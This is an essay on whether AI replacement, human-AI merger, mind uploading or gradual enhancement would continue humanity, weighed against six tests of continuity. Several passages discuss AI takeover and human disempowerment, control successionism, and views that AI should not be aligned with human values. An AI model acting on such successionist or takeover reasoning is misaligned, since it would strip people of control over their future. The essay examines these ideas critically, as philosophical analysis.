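# Replacement by AI, merger, uploading and enhancement: which of them continue humanity

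## Four possible futures and how to tell them apart

Many writers on artificial intelligence or human enhancement expect that something more capable than present-day people will one day hold the leading place that humans hold now, and they often call it humanity's successor. The word can mean AI systems that were never human, people who have joined their brains to such systems, human minds that run on computers, or the distant descendants of people who altered themselves a little at a time. These four futures differ greatly in who dies and who decides, and someone may welcome one of them while dreading another.

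In October 2026 the businessman Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's) to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He was comparing humanity to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing more to do. The philosopher Émile Torres, in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace the human species. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". Marcus may be right, but Musk did not say what the superintelligence would be. If it is a person with an AI system wired into the brain, a mind copied from someone's brain, or a descendant with rebuilt genes, then humanity would have become the superintelligence, and Marcus's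 objection would not apply.

### The four futures

In outright replacement, AI systems that were never human take humanity's place, and humans die out or no longer matter. People build these systems, which learn a great deal from human writing, but no part of any particular person is carried over into them. The takeover might be violent, or machines might gradually come to run an economy that serves machines, until too little land, food or money remains for humans. Torres, in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), likens such systems to "an invasive species let loose on an island".

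In a merger, living people join themselves to AI systems so closely that the two work as one mind or one agent. The usual proposal involves a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. A person who consults a chatbot many times a day has not merged with it in this sense. *AI as IA* (2025), an overview of ways to use AI for "intellectual augmentation", distinguishes plain aids to thinking from enhancements of the person, and both from the "genuine fusion between humans and machines" that some transhumanists want. These distinctions are less sharp for anyone who accepts the extended mind thesis, the philosophical claim that a notebook or a phone can be part of its owner's mind if the owner relies on it in the right way, and who may therefore conclude that merger began long ago with writing.

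Uploading means running a particular person's mind on a computer, using a detailed record of that person's brain. It would require a whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would, and nobody has yet made one of a human brain. As in outright replacement, computers would do the thinking, but an upload, unlike an AI system, would start with a particular person's memories, habits and attachments.

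Enhancement uses drugs, genetic changes or devices to raise people's abilities or lifespan beyond the present human range. A drug that let people live to 200 would count, but glasses do not, because they only restore ordinary sight. Any single step may be small, and hardly anyone would doubt that the person who takes it remains the same person. But many such steps over many generations might produce beings that present-day people could neither talk to nor have children with.

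Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits. Transhumanists often speak of the posthuman, a being that is descended from humans or made by them and has abilities far beyond the human range. The term covers both a superintelligent AI system and a much-altered great-grandchild, so, like "successor", it doesn't distinguish between them.

Successionism is the view that it is acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named it in 2024, using the term for people who expect AI to form new species, foresee that humans will die out as a result, and accept this. Torres quotes a later definition by the journalist Sigal Samuel, in which successionists regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold AI systems back, or even to align them with human values, because the systems could become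 morally better than people.

Both versions of successionism concern outright replacement. Many people who look forward to posthumans reject it because they want to become posthuman themselves. In the plan that Torres attributes to much of Silicon Valley, people build a superintelligence that does what they want, then use it to merge with machines and upload their minds. Under this plan, one person might go through three of the four futures in a lifetime, starting with a few enhancements. The four are therefore better thought of as kinds of change than as mutually exclusive outcomes.

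### Six tests of whether humanity continues

Writers on the subject appeal to at least six tests. They seldom state them all together, and they weigh them very differently.

1. Do the people now living survive?
2. Are the successors descended from us?
3. Does the biological species remain?
4. Do the successors inherit human values and culture?
5. Do humans still steer?
6. Did the people affected consent?

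One test is whether the some eight billion people now alive survive. Humanity can continue without them, as it has after the death of every earlier generation, but this test has the widest agreement. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Torres calls it the "consensus view" that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or involuntary early death. Even most of those who want humanity to disappear accept this view.

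Enhanced people descend from humans in the ordinary way, by birth. An upload has a different relation to its original, but one that still ties it to a particular human being. AI systems have makers, and some people call them humanity's children for that reason. Torres rejects the comparison and distinguishes futures in which the human lineage changes from those in which beings outside the lineage displace it. How much this distinction matters depends on whether one thinks lineage matters in itself or only because children usually resemble their parents and come to care about the same things.

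Whether *Homo sapiens* still exists is the closest to factual of the six questions, but the answer can be yes even if the outcome is very poor. Torres notes that estimates of the smallest population that could sustain the species range from 150 to 40,000 people. A reserve of 50,000 people would therefore preserve the species, but most people would consider it a poor sort of continuation.

The inheritance of values and culture does not always follow biological descent. An AI system that has learned from the whole of human literature might know and value more of it than a biological descendant 10,000 years from now, who may find Shakespeare incomprehensible. Inheritance is also a matter of degree. Present-day people have dropped many of their ancestors' values, and are glad to have dropped some of them, so the test must allow for some change. Presumably it depends on whether later beings reached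 their values in a way that earlier ones could recognise as learning or argument, and on whether anything essential was lost, though nobody has a list of what is essential.

Steering, at least, has a careful definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. A prisoner who sets goals but can't reach them lacks control. So does a contented pensioner who wishes only for things that would have happened anyway, even though every wish comes true. Chin and colleagues also hold that control comes in levels and is relative to a person or group, so people may keep it over small matters after losing it over large ones, and one group may have it where another has lost it.

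Consent matters most to people who think extinction is bad because of how it happens. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, which is like the difference between dying and being dead. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only Going Extinct can be bad. These views imply that nothing bad would happen if everyone on Earth freely decided to have no children and the last people died comfortably of old age. Further-loss views also count the badness of Being Extinct, such as the loss of all the good lives that people could have led. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took such a view, and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", even though everyone would have consented to it.

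Few writers apply all six tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilisational disaster, sorts outcomes by whether humans survive biologically, whether enough civilisational capacity remains, and whether people keep meaningful agency. It covers the species and steering tests, and partly covers culture through capacity, but leaves out descent and consent. Transhumanists tend to care more about living people and inheritance than about the species as such. Torres writes warmly of the species and its survival but also holds an equivalence view, so how the species is lost must matter more to Torres than the fact that it is gone.

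### Kinds of extinction

"Extinction" is as ambiguous as "successor". Torres's book *Human Extinction* distinguishes at least six kinds, three of which bear on the four futures. Torres explains two of them in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction also requires that *Homo sapiens* leave no successors, whether altered humans or superintelligent AI systems. An asteroid that sterilised the Earth next year would cause both, whereas AI systems that took over the planet and outlived the last human would cause only terminal extinction.

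The remaining kind is normative extinction, in which humanity has successors but they lack something that made humanity valuable. The obvious candidate is consciousness. AI systems might build cities, trade and send probes to other stars without experiencing any of it. Someone who thinks that value requires experience would regard that world as worthless, whatever it produced. Others would name love, freedom or a sense of humour, so what counts as normative extinction depends on what one thinks made humanity valuable. It can happen in any of the four futures. On some views, for example, enhanced people who had edited out grief might have undergone it.

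A species can also end without any population dying out. A lineage may change so much over time that its later members count as a different species from its earlier ones, even though every generation had offspring. Biologists call this phyletic extinction, or pseudoextinction. The boundary between the two species is partly a convention, because no mother of the old species ever gave birth to a child of the new one, and palaeontologists have to decide where to draw the line.

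Enhancement in small steps could end *Homo sapiens* in this way, only faster and on purpose. Under a literal reading of Torres's definition, that would be a terminal extinction, since the species would have disappeared entirely and forever. Yet it might involve no early death, no coercion and no moment at which anybody noticed. "Terminal extinction" thus covers both a massacre and gradual, voluntary enhancement, so knowing that a future includes it is little help in judging whether that future is bad. The comparison with fossils holds only if the whole lineage changes together, as phyletic extinction requires. If some people enhance themselves and others don't, the lineage splits, the old species lives on beside the new one, and how the two get along becomes the important question.

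### Who counts as humanity

All this affects what people mean by preventing human extinction. Torres, in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), contrasts two definitions of humanity. The ordinary one includes only *Homo sapiens*, while a broader one, common among futurists, also includes any successors, even entirely non-biological ones. Some people who use the broad definition require successors to have certain properties, such as a moral status comparable to that of present-day people.

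Two prominent philosophers openly use the broad sense. Nick Bostrom defines existential risks as threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or to its potential for desirable development, without mentioning human beings. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and extends "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agent that humans might give rise to. Truthdig quotes Ord's expectation that reaching this potential "would likely involve us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". If the question is whether the history that began on the African savannah continues, it would be odd for the answer to depend on species classification.

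To see how much the choice of definition matters, suppose that in 2300 the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies while a billion uploads go on running cities and writing novels. Humanity is then extinct on the ordinary definition but survives on the broad one. If the broad definition also requires moral status, nobody can say whether humanity has survived without knowing whether the uploads feel anything. All three verdicts would be the same if AI systems took the place of the uploads, so the broad definition does little to distinguish uploading from outright replacement. To distinguish them, a definition must also include descent or inheritance.

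Two people who both say they oppose human extinction may therefore want opposite things. One may want to preserve the species, and the other to see a better one replace it. Torres goes further, charging that many transhumanists in effect favour extinction. That charge needs an argument about what posthumans would do with the people who remained, not just a definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more cautious. It classes biological extinction as an existential catastrophe on the assumption that humanity's prospects would end with the species. It grants that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define continuity and revise the classification.

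In a June 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. As Torres recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. Thiel said that the question had many questions implicit in it, then answered yes. He added that he wanted a far deeper transformation, in which people could alter their hearts, minds and entire bodies. Torres treats the exchange as alarming. But Thiel's two statements are consistent if "the human race" includes people who have changed themselves beyond recognition, though not if it means only the species. Whatever other reasons he had, it was reasonable for Thiel to hesitate over a question with two meanings.

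### Who steers and who feels

Successionism likewise comes in two forms, and it is possible to hold either without the other.

Control successionism is the view that AI, not humans, should steer the future. A milder, related view is only that the form of government might change. Present institutions are bureaucracies made up of people, who have human faults. If engineers could build demonstrably incorruptible AI systems, it might make sense to give them some of the work, perhaps with a human checking the grand strategy. Many people who reject successionism could agree to that. The full view is that humans should not make the choices and judgments that decide the world's future or, in some versions, even those that decide their own lives.

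Experiential successionism is the view that a future enjoyed only by AI minds could be as good as a human one, or better. Its proponents argue that happiness, understanding and love are good wherever they occur, whether or not the mind that has them is biological. If AI systems could have these things too, and have more of them, a universe full of such systems would contain more of what matters. Critics can dispute the premise that AI systems can have experiences. They can also accept, as many people would, that those experiences would be good but deny that they would be an acceptable substitute for ours, just as parents can be delighted that other families have gifted children and still object to exchanging their own.

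A person who expects AI to govern well, and who wants humans to live happily under its government for a million years, is a control successionist only. It is rarer but coherent to be an experiential successionist only, and hold that humans should make every decision themselves and should eventually decide to fill the galaxy with AI minds and let humanity end. In terms of the six tests, humans give up steering under control successionism, and they give up the survival of people and of the species under experiential successionism. Both positions leave the question of consent largely open.

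Successionism may also attract people for reasons other than argument. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit proposes that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that ideologies which present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the pain. He may well be right about which ideas will catch on, but that doesn't settle whether they are true, since a comforting belief can be correct.

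### The futures against the tests

The entries below apply the tests to each of the four futures. Most are conditional, because a merger that employers forced on their workers would fare quite differently from one that everyone chose.

| Test | Outright replacement | Merger | Uploading | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people survive | No, or they live on without mattering | Yes for those who join; open for the rest | Disputed: is the running mind the same person? | Yes |
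| Successors descend from us | Not by birth; humans only make them | Yes: they are the same people and their children | Each comes from one person, by copying | Yes, by birth |
| The species remains | No, or as a remnant | Yes, while the human body does | Only if some people decline | Until the changes add up to a new species |
| Values and culture pass on | Only if the builders manage to pass them on | Yes at first; the AI part may alter them | Yes at first; copies may drift | Yes at first; may drift over generations |
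| Humans still steer | No | Only if the human part sets the goals | Yes, if uploads count as human and nothing abler overrules them | Yes, though the unenhanced may lose their say |
| Those affected consent | Hardly possible for everyone | Those who join may; others may get no choice | The original may; the copy cannot be asked beforehand | Adults may; children with altered genes cannot |

In the table, outright replacement does worst and enhancement does best. The entry for merger depends on whether the human part of a joined mind would make any of the decisions, and the entry for uploading depends on whether a copied mind is a surviving person. Both questions are unsettled. Enhancement does well partly because the table assesses one step at a time, and the answers may be different for a thousand steps taken together.

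### Three cases on which the tests disagree

Suppose that every living person chooses to upload, that the procedure destroys the brain, and that no biological human being remains. This future clearly fails the species test. It is terminal extinction, though not final extinction. Values and culture survive, at least at first, because each upload begins with the loyalties of a person who held them. The uploads also run their own affairs, and everyone agreed to the procedure.

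Whether anyone survived the upload depends on what makes somebody the same person over time, which philosophers dispute. The answer also affects whether people gave valid consent. Those who chose to upload presumably expected to wake up afterwards. If the theory they relied on is false, they agreed to one thing and got another, like a patient who consents to a sedative and is given poison. An equivalence theorist, who thinks painless and voluntary extinction is no misfortune, would therefore have to take a side on personal survival before deciding whether these deaths were voluntary. A further-loss theorist would instead consider whether the uploads have experiences and lead good lives. If they do, the future may have lost nothing. If they have no experiences, this is a case of normative extinction, and it would be hard to recognize because the uploads would seem sincere when they reported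 that all was well.

Uploading also raises a more ordinary worry about consent. The first billion people may upload freely, but the last thousand would be choosing in a world where hospitals had closed, farms had gone wild and everyone they loved lived on a server. They could still refuse, but they would lose far more by refusing than the first volunteers would have.

In the next case, a few people merge with AI systems and everyone else dies out. A reader's comment under Critch's essay *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* describes a milder version. The commenter expects a small number of people to pursue transhumanism to keep up with AI, first as cyborgs for a short period and then, within a few years, as purely digital humans. The vast majority would remain unenhanced and live as "wards of the state", at the mercy of the transhumans and the AI. The commenter considers this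 path risky but the only workable one, and does not think it requires sacrificing humanity. This scenario would turn into the case considered here if the wards lost their protection and died out.

Humanity continues by the test of descent, because the few are human beings and so are their children. This future also passes the test of inheritance, although the surviving values are those of a small and unusual sample. Humans still steer if the human part of each joined mind sets its goals. Humanity has not gone extinct on the broad definition, and even the species may persist if the few keep human bodies and number more than the minimum that Torres mentions. But nearly everybody has died, and nobody asked them, so this future fails the tests of survival and consent. Those two tests are about individuals, and a future can pass all the others even if billions of people die.

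Further-loss theories have some trouble explaining what went wrong here. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the second and third is far greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third forfeits the whole future. Longtermists, who hold that the distant future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, have estimated how many people it could contain. Torres cites estimates that digital people could number 10^45 per century in the Milky Way and at least 10^58 in the universe as a whole. Eight billion deaths are negligible next to such totals. If the merged few go on to settle the galaxy, simply adding up welfare would rank this future far above one in which everybody lives out a natural life on Earth and the species then ends quietly. Someone who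 finds that ranking monstrous has a reason to count consent and survival separately, and to deny that a large enough future population can outweigh them.

In the final scenario, humans live comfortably but decide nothing. AI systems govern, produce and plan. People are healthy and well fed, they marry and hold festivals, and their numbers stay steady. This future passes the tests of survival, species and culture, and no extinction has occurred, not even phyletic extinction. Humans have lost only their control over events. Although they still matter a good deal to one another, this future meets the definition of outright replacement because they no longer matter to what happens.

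Some of the people who build AI appear to expect something like this. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who thought superintelligence would likely lead to permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. The employee would have preferred a different outcome, but considered this one "much better" than everyone dying. Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks, found this attitude common there. These are one newcomer's impressions, but they suggest that resignation may lead to the same outcome as control successionism, even if nobody believes that AI ought to rule.

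Chin and colleagues draw some distinctions that help in judging whether this future is a loss at all if everyone in it is content. They report three mechanisms of disempowerment from earlier work by the philosopher Adam Bales: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. The comfortable humans suffer only disenfranchisement. They can get dinner, company and medical care, so they still set and achieve lower-level goals, but at the highest level they set none, or only those that the AI systems would have pursued regardless.

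Chin and colleagues ask whether people can choose and reach what they care about, which does not require people to command the AI systems either. A well-run service might help them do so without taking orders on every detail. Whether people could undo the arrangement would matter more, because Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of control. Shareholders who appoint a manager and never interfere still have control in this sense as long as they can dismiss the manager. The comfortable humans have delegated government if they could take it back and know enough to judge whether they should; if they could not take it back, they have lost control, and their comfort does not restore it. One generation's consent would not settle the matter for the next, which would be born under the same government with no way to leave it.

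## Enhancing people in small steps

Enhancement could transform a whole population even if everyone had human parents and nobody killed anyone. One generation might edit its children's genes to protect them against heart disease. The next might add a better memory, and later ones a calmer temper, sharper hearing or another fifty years of life. Parents in each generation would see only that their child was a little healthier or quicker than they were. After enough generations, people might differ from us more than we differ from Neanderthals. Philosophers disagree about whether humanity would have continued or ended.

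### What the methods can do in 2026

Doctors already use gene editing to treat some inherited diseases, such as sickle-cell disease, but patients do not pass those changes on to their children. *Heritable human genome editing*, an essay on genetics and human rights, explains that heritable editing alters sperm, eggs or early embryos, so later generations inherit the result. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. *The End Is Only the Beginning*, an essay on transhumanism in The American Scholar, recounts the worldwide condemnation that followed and his three-year prison sentence. Heritable editing remains outside ordinary medicine, and protecting a child from one virus is far from making a new kind of person.

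In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, tests the embryos and transfers the one the parents prefer, without altering its genes. This works well for many diseases caused by a single faulty gene. It works much less well for height or intelligence, which depend on thousands of genes with tiny effects. Parents can also choose only among the combinations that their own genes produce. Over many generations, selection could still change a population greatly, as dog breeding has shown.

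Stimulant drugs can make healthy people modestly more alert for a few hours. Far more people reach old age than a century ago, but the longest documented life is still that of Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who lived from 1875 to 1997. Enthusiasts have often expected more. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil hoped that ways to reverse ageing would arrive in the 2010s, and The American Scholar remarks that this date has passed. The dispute over posthumans therefore concerns technology that does not yet exist.

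### The case for becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present-day human could attain without new technology. He lists three such capacities: healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy and active), cognition and emotion. On this definition, someone with an ordinary mind who still played tennis at 200 would be posthuman. Bostrom argues that some posthuman lives would be very good to live, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He sets aside whether the change is feasible, what it would cost and how it would affect society, so an actual programme of enhancement could still be a bad idea even if he is right on both points.

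Bostrom begins with what people already want. They buy cars with air bags, see doctors and demand higher pay for dangerous work. In a survey he cites, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. These answers suggest that people have no settled view of how long they want to live, and that many of them imagine very old age as a long illness. He also argues that posthuman capacities would allow far more kinds of life than human capacities do, so it would be surprising if the best kinds were all among those we can already live. But the larger range must also contain more kinds of terrible life, which weakens this argument.

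A person benefits from a better life only if he or she survives to live it. In one of Bostrom's examples, an ordinary man named Joe Bloggs may admit that the composer Joseph Haydn had the better life, but he would gain nothing by turning into Haydn, because he would lose his memories, goals and personality. Bostrom thinks that a person who became posthuman could keep all of these. In his view, the case for survival is strongest if the changes are gradual, add capacities without removing old ones, and are freely and competently chosen by the person at each step. The person should also still be able to use the old capacities, keep old memories, many basic desires, and many friends and relations, and be able to fit the change into his or her life story.

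Bostrom's best argument here compares enhancement to growing up. An adult has far greater mental powers than an infant and remembers almost nothing of infancy. If an account of identity is so strict that becoming posthuman counts as a kind of death, then growing up counts as one too, yet people don't think it is bad for a child to grow up. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit have disputed what survival requires, but the comparison counts against any answer on which enhancement is bad and growing up is not.

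The comparison fits a single long life much better than a family line. A child who grows up is still there to enjoy being an adult, whereas the members of one generation die, and the thirty-fourth consists of other people who were born already altered. No one keeps memories or friendships from the beginning of the line to the end, so two of Bostrom's conditions fail. Life extension would narrow the gap, since someone who lived for 500 years might go through many of the changes themselves. Where change comes only through children, Bostrom's claim that it could be good for us gives his case little support, and the case depends on his claim that posthuman lives could be good for those who live them.

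In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, Bostrom (2005) argues that such beings would deserve the respect that people owe one another. He is replying to writers he calls bioconservatives, who oppose using technology to alter human nature. One of them, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, fears that liberal democracy will lose its basis if people give up the idea that all humans, and only humans, have a special moral status. Bostrom answers that respect can be extended to some without being taken from others, as when Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people. He holds that dignity depends on what a being is and could become, not on its origin.

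That is a good reason to treat posthumans well, but a poor reason to say that they continue humanity. If dignity does not depend on pedigree, a being with no human ancestors can also have full dignity. Bostrom accepts this, and would give moral recognition to all who need it, "flesh or silicon".

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar gave the best-known argument that enhancement could end humanity. His own summary, *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), limits the argument to radical enhancement, which raises human abilities far beyond what is currently possible. Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire* that Agar would accept genetic changes that made someone as good an athlete as today's champions, but rejects changes that would take people dramatically beyond Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting or Jeanne Calment's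 record lifespan.

Agar's argument depends on what he calls species-relativism, the claim that members of one species may rightly value things that have no value for members of another. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog essay by a reader broadly in favour of enhancement, sets out the argument that humans should pursue what honours or promotes their values, but radical enhancement may create beings who are not human, and whose experiences and ways of life may therefore lack value by human standards. Agar concludes that humans should not pursue radical enhancement. Since the premises establish only that this loss of value may happen, he also relies on a precautionary principle that where an outcome would be bad enough, those who want to proceed must show that it will not happen.

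Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sides with Agar against Bostrom, who expects that posthumans would still enjoy quantum physics and chess. Bronstein observes that few humans take great joy in picking lice out of one another's hair, as apes do. The losses Agar has in mind include long human relationships, a stable identity in adult life and the way people rise to adversity. Bostrom replies that a taste for the complex need not destroy a taste for the simple, as someone who has learnt to love Schoenberg can still enjoy a folk song. Either could be right about a particular change. A person with a better memory would probably go on loving the same people, while someone who could no longer feel lonely might not see the point of marriage.

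Agar's claim about species is weaker. He uses the biologists' definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with one another and not with outsiders, and thinks there is "a good chance" that radical enhancement would create a barrier to interbreeding. Blackford replies that the barrier would be mostly psychological, and perhaps no greater than those now between classes and cultures. People who did not age might marry mainly among themselves, as rich people in Hollywood do, without becoming a separate species. The definition also compares populations that live at the same time, so it is little help with phyletic extinction, where ancestors and descendants may live too far apart in time to breed.

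Blackford thinks that most of Agar's case rests instead on the problem of transformative change. Radical enhancement would alter the standards by which people judge it, so someone who made a terrible choice by present standards might be delighted with it afterwards. Agar predicts, for example, that people who did not age would become so afraid of accidental death that they would restrict their lives. He cites the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, who admits to being afraid of driving. Blackford suspects that this fear has more to do with de Grey himself than with longevity. He also points out that people make transformative choices all the time, such as having children or joining the army, and that they value being open to such change. But would-be parents can watch other parents, while people considering radical enhancement have no one to watch because nobody has yet been radically enhanced.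 Blackford considers this a reason to be cautious about radical enhancement, but not to refuse it.

Gradual change is a problem for Agar's own position. He accepts enhancement to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". If "currently" refers to whoever is alive at the time, each generation may go slightly beyond its own best, and a long series of moderate enhancements will add up to a radical one. If it always refers to people of the early twenty-first century, moderate enhancement has a fixed limit, and Agar has to explain why that limit should bind later people, who may have perfectly good lives somewhat above it.

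### The fear of a divided species

While Agar worries mainly about what people would lose by changing, Annas, Andrews and Isasi worry about what changed and unchanged people would do to each other. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) argues that cloning, if it worked, would lead to attempts to make better children, and that if those attempts succeeded, they would produce a new species or subspecies. Its members would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", while ordinary humans might attack first out of fear. Annas and colleagues call this a predictable potential for genocide, and class species-altering experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. They also believe that human rights rest on membership of one species, so that dividing the species would weaken the protection everyone now has.

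Annas and colleagues propose a treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. It would require governments to ban, by criminal law if necessary, any attempt to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with sperm, eggs or embryos that someone had intentionally modified in a heritable way. They argue that no scientist or company has the moral authority to redesign humans, and that only a body representing everyone on the planet could permit it. But their draft does not cover drugs, life extension without heritable changes, or selection among unmodified embryos, so a population could still change a great deal under it, only more slowly.

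Governments have not gone nearly so far. The Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003) describes how a United Nations committee debated a French-German proposal for a treaty against human cloning for two years, then suspended the talks by 80 votes to 79. In February 2005 the committee narrowly backed a text that calls on states to prohibit reproductive cloning, but the text is not binding, according to McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning*. If countries could not agree on a treaty against cloning, when hardly any of them wanted cloning, they would be much less likely to agree on one against all heritable enhancement.

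Bostrom replies to the genocide argument that modern societies already contain people of very unequal strength and intelligence, and that laws and institutions stop some from enslaving others. The tallest 90% of the population could gang up on the shortest tenth, for example, but they do not. He also doubts that two separate species would appear. He thinks a continuum is more likely, with many people enhanced in different ways and to different degrees, overlapping with people who are not enhanced.

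The comparison with height is persuasive for modest enhancement but gets weaker as the gap widens. Tall people are not much more capable than short people, and need them as colleagues, customers and spouses. Bronstein reports Agar's fear that the gap between posthumans and humans might resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees, and our treatment of chimpanzees is worrying. Whether there is a continuum between enhanced and unenhanced people depends heavily on price. If enhancement is as cheap as vaccination, Bostrom is probably right. If it costs as much as a house, the rich could become far more capable than everyone else within a few generations, and Bronstein notes that people too poor to get malaria treatment would never face a choice about enhancement. The danger of such a divide supports wide access at least as much as it supports a ban.

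Torres charges that many transhumanists in effect favour extinction. The charge depends on a similar fear, that *Homo sapiens* would probably not survive in a world ruled by posthumans. This, too, is a prediction about a world where only some people become posthuman. If everyone changed together, there would be no ordinary humans left for posthumans to mistreat.

### Thirty-four generations

According to the argument from small steps, if it is acceptable for children to differ slightly from their parents, and for their own children to differ slightly from them, then any amount of difference seems acceptable, since small steps can add up to it.

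An invented example shows the problem with comparing each generation only with the one before. Suppose a single number could measure how closely people resemble a starting generation, and each generation kept 98% of the resemblance the last one had. Then 82% of the original resemblance would remain after 10 generations, about 50% after 34, and 13% after 100. No family would see a change of more than 2%, so parents who asked only whether their children were enough like themselves would answer yes every time, even when 1% of the original resemblance was left.

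Approving each step therefore does not settle whether the end point is acceptable. Each person in a line may be enough like the next even though the first and last have almost nothing in common. Anyone who cares about the total change has to compare each generation with the starting point as well as with its parents.

It does not follow that some step must be forbidden. The figures do not show that half the original resemblance is too little. A population that kept every human capacity and added a dozen new ones would resemble us less without having lost anything, and Bostrom recommends this kind of change. Even if the end point were unacceptable, no particular step would have to be the wrong one. People could limit the total change by stopping after 20 generations or after 30, or by undoing an old change when they made a new one. The illustration also assumes that all the changes go in the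 same direction, but real changes might not.

Blackford recommends small steps for a different reason. He wants any path to radical enhancement to pass through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock and decide whether to go on. These pauses would catch side effects and visible social harm, but they would be worse at catching lost values, because the people taking stock in the twentieth generation would already have the altered values. If their grandparents had edited out grief, they might report that nothing was missing. But Blackford points out that the judgment of ancestors is not reliable either, since earlier generations who foresaw the loosening of sexual taboos might have prevented changes that many people now welcome. The best available check may be to keep some variety, so that people with and without a given change can compare their lives.

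Bostrom's earlier paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) explores how gradual change could end badly. Unguided evolution could keep producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation while slowly eliminating every kind of being we care about. He argues that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to control human evolution. This is in tension with his defence of individual choice, but the two are compatible if people may choose freely until the total change begins to threaten something essential.

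### Repairing people and augmenting them

Another way to decide where to stop is to allow repair and refuse augmentation. Repair restores an ability that disease or injury has damaged, while augmentation improves one that was working normally. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on human rights and biomedicine, makes some use of this distinction. It permits changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and forbids any intended to alter the genomes of descendants.

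The distinction between therapy and enhancement may help a health service decide what to pay for, but it does not mark the point at which people stop being human. Blackford notes that some scientists now regard ageing as a disease, although most people in the debate treat its reversal as a standard case of enhancement. Suppose a doctor restores a 90-year-old's heart to its condition at 30, then does the same for the arteries and the brain, and repeats the treatment every few decades. Each treatment is a repair, but a patient who is still healthy at 300 is posthuman by Bostrom's definition. Many enhancements, such as a drug that gave an average student an above-average memory, would leave people well inside the human range.

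Both religious and secular thinkers want to protect something in people from technology. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour and capital. The bioethicist Leon Kass, whom Bostrom quotes at length, asks for special respect for the nature that humans have received as a gift. Bostrom replies that some of nature's gifts are poisoned, among them cancer, dementia and a readiness to commit genocide. His reply defeats the view that whatever is natural is good, but not the more modest view that some parts of human nature are precious and that people should know which parts before they start replacing them.

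A common objection to all such views is that there is no fixed human nature to protect. The American Scholar traces it to Pico della Mirandola, the Renaissance philosopher who imagined God telling mankind to shape itself however it preferred. Bostrom adds that we might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. Both are right that the category has changed and has blurred edges, but such a category can still exclude things, just as noon is clearly not night even though nobody can say exactly when dusk becomes night.

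The philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor defends humanism without assuming a fixed human nature or opposing technology. In an interview, Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she concedes that humanists were often wrong to treat humans as exceptional, for instance by denying that animals have feelings or intelligence. But she resists the idea that contempt for humanity is therefore enlightened. She sees that contempt as a symptom of loneliness, exhaustion and failing institutions, which have left people with little faith in one another. Her diagnosis may well explain part of transhumanism's appeal, but it does not refute transhumanists. As Blackford argues against earlier critics, a person can be dissatisfied with arthritis or a short temper without hating the human race. Her account is most useful for asking whether a proposed enhancement would fix a fault in people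 or in the conditions they live in.

### Speed, reversal and choice

Inherited enhancement can go no faster than people have children. At 25 years per generation, the illustration's 34 generations would take 850 years. *Should we rage rage against dying mites*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that this is extremely fast by the standards of natural selection. But it is very slow compared with AI. Developers release more capable systems every few months, so outright replacement could begin and end within one lifetime. Drugs, life extension and brain implants might also change people within a lifetime, so slowness offers less protection in those cases.

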